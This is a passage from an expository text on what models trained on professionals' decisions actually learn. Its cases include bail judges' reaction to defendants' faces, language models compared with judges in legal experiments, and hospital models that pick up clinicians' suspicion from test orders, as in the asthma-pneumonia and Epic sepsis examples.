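These are correlations, and judges also hear things that the data omit, such as the police account and statements from lawyers or relatives. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore ran an experiment in which members of the public decided whom to detain. The participants saw criminal records paired with randomly altered faces, and they too were more likely to detain people who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. This shows that appearance can influence such decisions, although the participants were not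 judges.

### Whether the face is a sign of risk

Judges could defend the use of appearance if it were a good sign of risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan tested this for rearrest. When a defendant's predicted risk of rearrest was 10 percentage points higher, judges were about 6.1 points more likely to detain them. When the photograph model's prediction was 10 points higher, they were about 7.0 points more likely to do so. If judges used the face only as a sign of risk, each 10 points on the photograph model would have to go with an increase in rearrest risk of

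10 × 0.6963 / 0.6103 ≈ 11.4 points.

Among released defendants, the actual increase was 6.1 points. For the average across all defendants to reach 11.4 points, the relationship would have to be nearly five times as strong among those in jail, which the researchers find implausible. They tentatively conclude that judges' use of defendants' faces reflects error.

The calculation also shows that the face has some connection with recorded rearrests, a little over half as strong as the defence would require. Part of this connection may exist because police are also quicker to arrest people who look a certain way. The test doesn't measure the risk of flight, which the law also allows judges to consider. Someone without a stable home may look unkempt and also be more likely to miss a court date. The researchers report that the two features don't seem to be simple stand-ins for poverty, drug use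 or mental illness, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The photograph model therefore seems to have learned something that really does influence judges' decisions, although bail law gives judges little reason to let it. A better model of the same judges would learn this influence more accurately and score higher as a result.

### Unstated norms and biases

The decisions a model is trained on don't show whether a pattern like this is a bias or an unstated norm. Like the behavior seen by Hart's observer at the traffic light, they show the pattern but not whether judges treat it as a reason for deciding as they do.

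Whether all judges share a pattern does not settle whether it is a norm, because the French judges may differ legitimately and a whole bench can share a prejudice. A shared prejudice is also harder to correct. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues from a formal model of decisions that algorithms can remove a human bias only if the human decisions in the training data are noisy enough, and that otherwise the algorithms reproduce the bias or make it worse. In bail decisions, for example, records can show that judges were wrong to jail untidy defendants only if some judges released such defendants and their behavior was recorded.

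Whether practitioners recognise a pattern is also weak evidence. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society did not recognise what the algorithm had found in the photographs, and Ludwig and Mullainathan count this against the idea that the face is a well-understood sign of risk. But the staff were not judges, experts often rely on cues they can't describe, and failing to notice an influence is different from rejecting it.

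It would be more informative to tell judges about the pattern and ask whether they would defend it. A judge who gives great weight to the distance from school can explain in the judgment how it affects the child's day, and the parents can argue about it. A judge could hardly give untidy hair as a reason for keeping someone in jail, and a factor that judges act on but could not openly give as a reason is probably a bias.

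This test can fail too, because people are good at finding respectable reasons for their decisions afterwards. A judge might say that untidiness shows an unstable life. A profession may also sincerely defend a standard that later generations call a prejudice. Courts in several countries, for instance, once openly presumed that young children belonged with their mothers.

Evidence about whether a habit serves the purpose of the decision can help in such cases. If untidy defendants miss court and reoffend no more often than other defendants with similar records, the argument about an unstable life fails, even if judges accept it. Researchers can check this for bail, at least among defendants whom some judges release, but the custody records don't allow a similar check because they don't show how the child fared after the ruling.

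A more practical test for custody would be to give several judges the same file, change one fact at a time and ask for their reasons. Zambrano wanted to give judges identical cases but reports that recruiting them was impractical, partly because judges tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent.

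## Language models given the same cases as judges

Two law professors, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, gave a group of American judges the same case. Other researchers later gave nearly the same case file to a language model and compared its decisions with the judges'.

The models in the custody and bail studies learned only from past cases, but a large language model has also been trained on statutes, textbooks and commentary, which state many legal norms outright. If it applies a rule correctly, it may have learned the rule from a textbook, so its success doesn't show that the rule can be learned from court records alone. But where judges depart from the law as textbooks state it, the model's answers can show whether it has learned the judges' practice or the textbook rule.

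### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to imagine sitting on the appeal court of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was what counts as aiding and abetting war crimes, which the tribunal's statute forbids but does not define. The judges had just under an hour to read the briefs, the agreed facts, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision, and to uphold or overturn the conviction.

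Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant independently. The precedent favoured either upholding the conviction or overturning it, and the defendant was either a regretful, conciliatory Croat or a hateful Serb nationalist. A defendant's character may affect the sentence but has no bearing on whether they committed the crime.

The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the defendant's character had a large one. Judges upheld the two men's convictions at rates that differed by 45 percentage points. Yet their written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's character. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools and found that the students' decisions depended on the precedent and not on sympathy for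 the defendant.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy. GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students in 85% of theirs, according to *Study*, a Tech.co news article.

*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes how they then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. In one attempt they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. Its responses mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. GPT-4o's failure to predict the judges' decisions is understandable, since law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had also expected the precedent to matter more than the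 defendant's character.

This formalism more likely comes from training than from the model's architecture, in which the summary suggests it is deeply embedded. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a transformer, the same general type of network as GPT-4o, on fifteen years of US Supreme Court data to learn the preferences of individual justices. It correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes in the test term. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner argued that ordinary language models learn the "official story" of law, the reasoning that judges publish. The war crimes experiment shows how much that story can omit. A model trained on the judges' written reasons would have learned that precedent matters but missed the influence of character, which a model fitted to their verdicts and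 the facts about each defendant would have learned.

### How far the contrast holds

Thirty-one judges are not many. With about 15 judges for each defendant, a difference of 45 points has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges from seven countries, including 29 from the United States. The gap between the two defendants shrank to nine points, and the American judges account for much of what remained. If each country's judges were split evenly between the two defendants, the gap among the other 270 judges was only about

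(299 × 9 − 29 × 45) / 270 ≈ 5 points.

This effect is about as large as that of precedent, which was five or six points in the full sample. Neither effect was statistically clear. The evidence that judges care more about sympathy than about law therefore comes largely from one small group of Americans.

There is also a legal explanation for the American judges' indifference to precedent. The earlier decision that favoured overturning the conviction defined aiding and abetting in a way that would have cleared the defendant, but it discussed the definition only briefly and its outcome didn't depend on that definition. Common-law judges don't usually treat such remarks as binding. An experienced judge could reasonably have given the decision little weight, so GPT-4o's stronger response to it may show a poorer grasp of how precedent works.

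This can't be the whole explanation, because a much stronger precedent had little effect on judges elsewhere. In the other six countries, some judges received a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision on exactly the same facts. They upheld the conviction only about six percentage points less often than judges whose precedent pointed the other way. However, most of these countries have no strict doctrine of binding precedent.

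GPT-4o may also have recognised the case, which Spamann and Klöhn adapted from the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić. They hid from each judge that the tribunal had decided the question both ways, but both decisions are public and may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Memorisation alone wouldn't explain GPT-4o's results, though, because its answer changed with the precedent in the prompt.

### Rules and standards in a car accident case

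A second experiment had clearer right answers. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a dispute over a car accident and asked which state's law applied. The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.

In half of the design, the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. Lawyers call this a rule, as opposed to a standard, because a single fact determines the answer. In the other half, the court sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. This is a standard, because it tells judges what to consider but lets them decide how to weigh it. Under that standard, the parties' shared home state had the stronger claim, so the two approaches led to different answers.

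The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule. Under the standard, they followed it less than half the time, about what random guessing between the two possible answers would produce. Making one party more sympathetic had no detectable effect.

Posner and Saran gave this case to newer language models for a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard, although some other models made errors. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they concede that a judge who departs from a standard may be using the discretion it allows.

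A perfect score on this test covers very little law, because two courts and two accident locations make only four legal problems. Changing who seems sympathetic adds no new ones, and running a model on them many times measures its consistency, not the range of problems it can handle. Still, the judges faced the same four problems and did much worse.

The judges' mistakes under the standard may have come partly from habit. Spamann and Klerman (2023), in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, a short summary of the experiment, report that judges who should have applied the standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule instead. This resembles shortcut learning more than wise discretion. But the judges also leaned somewhat towards the injured party, and some seem to have avoided law that capped damages, perhaps to prevent an unfair result.

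### Better law or a missing practice

Legal theorists call a judge who simply applies the stated law a formalist, in contrast to the kind of judge legal realists describe. GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved as formalists. The models may have learned the norms of judging better than the judges, who are distracted by irrelevant facts and make mistakes. Or the models may have learned only the stated rules, and not the unwritten practice of departing from a rule when it would produce an injustice.

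Posner and Saran favour the second interpretation. They argue that human judges' ability to depart from rules that lead to bad results is a strength. They also point out that GPT-4o decided like the students, so anyone who thinks it did better than the judges must think the students did too. But the students could have been better than the judges at this task and worse at the rest of a judge's job, such as assessing witnesses. They may have read the precedent carefully because law school had recently trained them to.

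The war crimes case is also a poor example of a justified departure. Both defendants had done the same things, and the law already lets a judge consider remorse when sentencing. It is hard to see what injustice a judge would prevent by upholding one man's conviction and overturning the other's. None of the judges defended doing so in their written reasons, which suggests bias rather than an unstated norm.

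Some judges deny that they depart from rules in this way. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, a conversation about the GPT-4o experiment, Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, says she will "hold my nose" and follow binding law that leads to a bad result. She might add a footnote explaining her objection, or urge the appeals court to reconsider. She also says bankruptcy judges have some limited power to do what is fair. On this account, the law itself gives judges ways to respond to injustice, and a model could learn about them from legal texts.

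The accident case gives the second interpretation more support, because a cap on damages can leave a badly injured person without full compensation. But the experiment did not vary how unfair the result would be, so it can't show whether unfairness caused the departures.

### The letter and the purpose of a rule

Ignoring sympathy is different from ignoring purpose. A defendant's remorse has nothing to do with why the law forbids aiding war crimes, so a model could disregard it and still understand what the law is for. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested purpose directly, using everyday rules. In one example, a restaurant forbids dogs in order to stop noisy pets from disturbing its customers. Four customers then arrive:

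| Customer | Breaks the letter of the rule | Defeats its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
| Brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| Brings a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| Brings a friend to lunch | No | No |

The researchers asked 115 people and four language models, including GPT-4o, to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that each customer broke the rule. Some cases came from published studies. The researchers wrote others after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers to those.

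Both a rule's letter and its purpose affected the ratings that people and models gave. In the new cases, defeating the purpose raised the models' ratings by about 2.4 to 3.2 points, including those of GPT-4o, which had been formalist in the war crimes experiment. The researchers had expected the old and new cases to produce the same results, but people and every model gave slightly less weight to the letter in the new ones. Memorised answers would not explain why the models shifted in the same direction as people.

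Nunes and colleagues repeated the test with four newer models, changing the instructions and reversing the rating scale. The models' average ratings still correlated strongly with people's, with a median correlation of about 0.91. This figure says little about purpose, however, because in half of the cases letter and purpose agree. In a related experiment, breaking the letter raised the share of people who saw a violation by 0.657, and defeating the purpose raised it by 0.242, when people had to wait 15 seconds before answering. If these two effects simply add up and the rules are otherwise alike, a model that ignored purpose entirely would have a correlation with those people of

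0.657 / √(0.657² + 0.242²) ≈ 0.94.

The direct effect of purpose on the ratings is therefore much better evidence than the correlation. That effect persisted under every instruction and scale.

The related experiment offered another check for memorisation. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to purpose than people who must wait before answering. Telling a model to hurry doesn't change how long it computes a one-word answer, so the instruction shouldn't affect the answers of a model that has mastered the concept. It didn't affect those of GPT-4o or Llama 3.2. The answers of Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people's. These models may have memorised the published result, or they may have been imitating a hurried person, since the prompts told them to act as study participants. These effects were much less stable across changes to the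 prompts than those of letter and purpose.

The most recent models in the study, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also took both letter and purpose into account. Longer reasoning made no detectable difference for most of them, but it led Claude Sonnet 5 to give somewhat less weight to the letter. In a small sample of written reasoning, mostly from an open-weight OpenAI model, few passages mentioned purpose, even in cases where only the purpose counted against the customer. A model's stated reasons, like the judges' written opinions, may leave out something that affects its answers.

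These experiments are limited evidence about judging. The human participants were online volunteers, not judges. Someone can also think that a service dog breaks the rule but that its owner should be allowed to stay. The prompts stated each rule's purpose, so the models did not have to infer it from decisions or choose between several purposes.

Real legal texts may be harder for models. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found in *Not ready for the bench* that models' interpretations of legal language changed with the format of the question and matched human judgments poorly. Nunes and colleagues averaged many answers to simple cases. An average can track human opinion well even when individual answers are unreliable, but a litigant gets only one answer.

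### When the law leaves more room

Despite the formalist results, Liu (2026) found in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* that irrelevant facts can influence language models on questions that no precise rule settles. Five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, rated a student's moral character on a nine-point scale. Their ratings were 0.5 to 1.9 points higher if a classmate had broken the student's iPad, although being a victim doesn't make anyone more virtuous. People show the same "virtuous victim" effect, at about 0.5 points.

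Liu also tested halo effects, in which a person's or company's prestige influences unrelated judgments. In a discrimination case, the models awarded workers 1.6 to 3 times as much compensation if the employer was a prestigious company, compared with three times as much in the human benchmark. An expert witness's university influenced the models less than it influenced people. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used one scenario for each effect and about ten answers per prompt, and some models refused to answer. But the contrast with GPT-5's perfect score makes sense, because the place of an accident can determine which law applies, while no legal rule determines the size of an award.

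Models can also differ from one another as much as judges do when the law leaves a choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which models were asked whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. A court that replaced several judges with one model would get more consistent decisions, but those decisions could depend on which company supplied the model.

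Closeness to the average judge also doesn't establish which model is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. This can be easy when judges disagree. If three judges give two, four and six years, their sentences differ from the four-year average by a mean of 1.33 years. A model that always gives five years is only one year away. The average also preserves any bias that the judges share.

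### Testing for justified departures

To find out whether the models are missing a real practice among judges, researchers would have to vary how unjust the result of applying the law is. In the accident case, they could keep the applicable law fixed and change how much of an injured person's medical costs the damages cap would leave unpaid. They could separately vary something that should not matter, such as how likeable the person is. If judges departed from the rule more often as the result became harsher, but not as the person became more likeable, that would be good evidence that they do so to avoid injustice. If the departures showed no pattern, or depended on likeability, the models' strict application of the law would look better.

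The participants would need to be real judges, because lay people behave very differently from judges in specifically legal tasks, according to Holste and Spamann's review of such experiments, *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2023). As with the bail judges' habits, it would also help to ask other judges whether they would defend the departures, and to check whether appeal courts uphold them.

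Researchers could give the models the same cases with and without a sentence explaining that courts may depart from the rule to avoid serious injustice. A model that departed from the rule in the right cases only after reading the sentence could apply the practice but would not have learned that it exists. Training on judges' decisions might teach it that, but if the records were like those of the 31 American judges, the model would also learn to favour the conciliatory defendant.

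## Hospital records as traces of clinicians' suspicion

Judges usually have to give reasons for their decisions, even if those reasons are incomplete. Hospital records contain far fewer explanations. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* that an electronic health record documents what happened to a patient and when, but not why. It may show that a doctor ordered a blood test at 4 am and that the result was normal, but not what worried the doctor.

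A test order reflects a clinician's suspicion as well as the patient's condition, because clinicians run more tests on people they are worried about. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those with a severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients.

In most of the legal studies, the model had to predict a professional's decision. Hospital models more often predict what happens to the patient, such as death or an infection, and have clinicians' decisions among their inputs. Such a model can score well by picking up clinicians' judgement of who is in danger, without learning what that judgement is based on.

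### Blood tests at four in the morning

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined how ordering a laboratory test related to survival, separately from the test's result. They used the records of 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, and checked who was still alive three years after that year ended. For 233 of 272 kinds of test, patients with the test on record had clearly different odds of survival from those without it, regardless of the result and after adjustment for age, sex and race. Having had the test was usually associated with lower survival, but 22 tests were associated with higher survival, including cholesterol tests, which doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

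The white blood cell count, which can reveal an infection, shows how much it matters when a test is done. Of the patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Survival was lower still, at 78.9%, among patients who had a normal count less than a day after their previous test, compared with over 95% among those who had an abnormal count at least a year after their previous test.

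Agniel and colleagues then built two small models to predict survival from each kind of test. One used the results of a patient's last two tests, and the other used the hour, the day of the week and the time between the two tests. For 174 kinds of test, at least one model improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of those 174 (68%).

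Much of this advantage came from the gap between tests. When the researchers used only one test per patient, the hour of the test was the best single predictor for 104 kinds of test, and the value of the result was the best for 106. The models were also deliberately simple, and a model that read many results together, as a doctor does, would get more information from them. For most kinds of test with two readings, the best model used both timing and results, so each adds some information that the other lacks.

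A 4 am test may also not reflect a particular doctor's worry. Agniel and colleagues attribute the pattern to doctors generally seeing only sick patients at that hour. But Kervezee and colleagues note that hospitals typically take routine blood samples in the early morning, so the hour may indicate only that the patient was staying in hospital. Agniel and colleagues checked this and found that the setting explained some, but not all, of the link between the hour and survival.

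Either way, the hour of the test doesn't harm anyone, and Agniel and colleagues remark that no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chances. The pattern comes from something like a norm that staff should not take blood in the middle of the night without a good reason. A model that treats night-time tests as a bad sign has learned a regularity produced by that norm, but not the medical reasons for the tests. It would go wrong at a hospital that took everybody's blood at 4 am, much as the fee-waiver model would if the court redesigned its forms.

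### Predicting from the hospital bill

If orders carry so much information, a model might predict well from them alone. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested this on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. They distinguish "clinician-initiated" data, such as non-routine test orders, prescriptions and referrals, from data that require no clinical judgement, such as routine orders and direct measurements of the patient. An order for an unusual test counts as clinician-initiated, but the test's result never does.

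The researchers used administrative data, which contain no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. They trained models on three nested sets:

1. Age, sex, race, marital status and type of insurance.
2. All of the above, plus what the hospital knew on admission, such as whether the case was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty.
3. All of the above, plus every charge from the first calendar day, such as a chest X-ray, a blood culture or a dose of aspirin.

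They compared the third set with the best published scores of models that used full electronic records from two hospitals, including notes and results. The last column shows the charges model's advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) as a share of the full-record model's advantage.

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records | Share of the advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
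| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", meaning that they detect what the clinician already suspects. They warn that this could confuse people. If a doctor orders a test for a suspected dangerous condition and a normal result rules it out, a model that relies on the order will still rate the patient as high risk until it receives the doctor's next steps. The doctor may then order more tests to find out why, which makes the new records differ from those the model learned from.

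Like the sufficiency test in the tribunal study, the comparison shows that a model could do well using clinicians' actions, but not that the full-record models did well that way. The two sets of scores also come from different patients. The charges model was at a disadvantage because it had only half an hour of data for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, while the full-record models had 24 hours.

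The charges model also contains information that doesn't come from clinicians' suspicion, such as the patient's age. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that models without any charges already captured most of the signal. It is also debatable whether 0.89 is close to 0.95. Given one patient who dies and one who survives, the charges model ranks the pair wrongly 11% of the time, more than twice as often as the full-record model, which does so 5% of the time.

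Even so, the study suggests a useful baseline, a model trained only on clinicians' actions. Before developers claim that a new model can guide decisions about individual patients, they should show that it beats this baseline and that the improvement comes from data such as scans or continuous monitoring. Otherwise, the improvement could come from the doctors' notes in full records, which can express suspicion even more directly than orders do. The fairest baseline would use the same patients and cut-off time as the new model, since the published scores might be too easy or too hard to beat at another hospital.

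### How good care made asthma look safe

Clinicians' actions revealed danger in the bill study, but they can also hide it, because clinicians treat the patients they are worried about and the treatment often works. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home.

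One of the programs learned explicit rules from the records, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk for patients who don't get hospital care. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent patients with both illnesses straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

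Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die under the usual care. Of those with asthma, 25% would die at home but only 5% in intensive care. If doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% with asthma and 10% without it. A model trained on these records correctly learns what happens to patients under the usual care. But the hospital wants to know whom it can safely send home, and the model is dangerously wrong about that because it rates patients with asthma as low risk when 25% of them would die at home.

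The pattern depends on how consistently doctors follow the norm. If they sent only three quarters of the patients with asthma to intensive care and the rest home, the recorded death rate would be

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10%,

the same as for everyone else. If they sent fewer than that, asthma would look dangerous in the records, as it is. The more reliably doctors follow a good norm in this example, the more misleading a trace it leaves.

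An ordinary held-out test would not reveal the error, because the patients with asthma in the test set also received intensive care. The model would even score better for predicting that they would survive. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers decided not to use the networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, for instance by leaving asthma out of the data, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

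Caruana and colleagues later used data from 14,199 pneumonia patients in the same project to train a model that people can inspect. It adds up risk scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and displays each score as a graph. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of any other method they compared on these patients. The model again treated asthma as protective. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. It gave a lower risk to patients with no blood urea measurement, presumably because doctors don't order that test for people who look well.

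An expert can correct such a model by deleting or redrawing the asthma graph, but only if they already know that asthma is dangerous. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining might not be enough, because wheezing, another of the 46 features, could carry part of the same pattern. The explanation is also less certain than retellings suggest. Caruana and colleagues give no figures comparing patients with asthma inside and outside intensive care. They suspect that patients with lung disease or chest pain may get care earlier, which could also be true of people with asthma.

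The records contained the norm in their data on treatment, not in their data on deaths. A model trained to predict where doctors sent each patient would probably have learned that pneumonia with asthma calls for intensive care. Attempts to recover treatment standards from doctors' orders are based on the same idea.

### A sepsis model before doctors act

A warning system has to be right early enough to change what clinicians do. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the Epic Sepsis Model, the widely used system that had done badly in an earlier external evaluation, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, built the model to recalculate each patient's sepsis risk every 20 minutes. The model's inputs include whether the patient has received antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection.

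The researchers used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times. The third was when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which can indicate that they suspected sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, the first such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The last two columns use the hospital's own threshold for an alert.

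| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The 5% in the last column is no better either. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays, so before clinicians acted, a patient with an alert was about as likely to develop it as any other patient. The AUROC of 0.87 is mostly due to leakage, since it includes predictions the model made after the patient already had sepsis.

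The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is harder to interpret, because predicting earlier is harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If Epic's model would have lost the same 0.09 anyway, its greater dependence on what clinicians had done explains only about 0.06 of its 0.15 fall. This rough estimate suggests that clinicians' suspicion was only part of the reason for the fall.

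The method may also make both models look worse than they are. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. The researchers used each patient's highest score, and a longer stay gives more chances for a high one, which could explain why Epic's model had an AUROC slightly below 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of the model have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so the results depend heavily on the choice of hospitals and methods.

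Epic replied that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. This is compatible with the Michigan result, because an alert that repeats one doctor's suspicion might still prompt a colleague to act. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not lead to earlier antibiotics.

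Epic released a second version in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 stays in four health systems, but also many false alarms. The new version still uses medicines and procedures as inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). A high AUROC alone therefore doesn't show that the model can warn clinicians before they act, and hospitals would benefit from repeating the timing test.

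### Results and testing patterns in cancer care

Some researchers now routinely measure how much testing patterns contribute to a model's predictions. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) or ovarian cancer. The model used 10 to 30 days of results to predict which of 162 complications doctors would newly record in the next two years.

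The researchers took several steps to limit the influence of clinicians' suspicion. They used only 39 routine tests, which hospitals mostly run in fixed panels, so a sodium result doesn't imply that anyone was worried about sodium. They averaged repeated tests from the same day. A separate model filled in missing values, so the main model's input did not show which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day. The main model could still use the number of testing days and the gaps between them.

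To measure how much this remaining information was worth, the researchers trained another model only on the number of measurements and the time they spanned. Its average AUROC was 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. Testing patterns alone therefore gave

(0.649 − 0.5) / (0.734 − 0.5) ≈ 64%

of the full model's advantage over guessing, even after all these precautions.

Lübberstedt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their model relies on test results and not on testing patterns. Their best evidence is a second check, in which they shuffled the tests so that a potassium value, for example, might appear in the place for albumin. This left the amount of testing unchanged, but the AUROC fell to 0.57. A model that relied mainly on the amount of testing should have stayed near 0.649. The check is not conclusive, because the model had never encountered such nonsensical results,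 and they could also have disrupted its use of testing patterns. Retraining the model with a fixed number of evenly spaced measurements per patient would be a cleaner test.

Other results support the researchers' view. Hiding glucose reduced the diabetes score more than hiding any other test, and hiding estimates of kidney function reduced the kidney disease score the most. The researchers also excluded complications recorded soon after the blood tests, in case the tests were part of the investigation that led to the diagnosis. When they required a gap of at least 90 days, the AUROC was unchanged for death and fell by 0.03 to 0.06 for the other groups of complications.

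A gap can't remove every effect of suspicion, because the label also depends on what doctors did. A complication counts only if someone records it, and closely watched patients have more chances to be diagnosed. The 0.649 may therefore partly reflect who gets diagnosed, not only who gets ill. The same problem could affect larger models trained on whole patient histories, in which orders, results and diagnoses all appear as events.

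### When suspicion is useful information

Agniel and colleagues argue against removing these traces, because treating them as noise wastes information. An order at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, and much of this appears nowhere else in the record. Nurses' suspicions can be just as valuable. In their review *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015) note that nurses often rely on intuition, not routine vital signs, to recognise that a patient is getting worse.

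An early warning system called CONCERN deliberately uses these traces of suspicion. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that nurses record their concerns in places colleagues rarely read, such as comments on charts. CONCERN looks for record-keeping patterns that suggest nurses are watching a patient more closely than usual, and shows the resulting risk to the whole team. It could also help when nurses are worried about a patient whose vital signs haven't changed, a worry that *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) points out is hard for them to justify.

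This use is legitimate because it is open about where the information comes from and passes it to people who may not have it. Its designers also chose a suitable test. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* is the protocol for a randomised trial designed to measure whether the system reduces deaths, cardiac arrests and time in hospital, which a high AUROC could not show.

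The same information is much less useful to the person it came from, and can mislead them. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of sepsis, which is odds of 1 to 4, and orders a blood culture. The model's score rises only because of the order. If the doctor treats the higher score as independent evidence that triples the odds, the odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. The doctor's estimate has more than doubled without any new information about the patient.

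Suspicion is also a reasonable input when the prediction won't guide a patient's treatment. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models to plan staffing, since a manager needs to know how many patients are very ill, even if their doctors already know. Agniel and colleagues add that researchers with insurance claims but no test results could use short gaps between tests as a sign that a result was abnormal.

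Even these uses depend on clinicians being suspicious of the right people. If doctors take one group's symptoms less seriously and order fewer tests, a model will tend to rate those patients as healthier than they are. The meaning of an order can also change. In the Michigan study, 38% of the lactate orders for sepsis patients came from a standard bundle of orders, so some may have reflected a protocol more than an individual doctor's judgement. If a hospital started ordering the test for everyone with a fever, orders would do little to identify who was in danger, and the hospital would have to retrain any model that relied on them.

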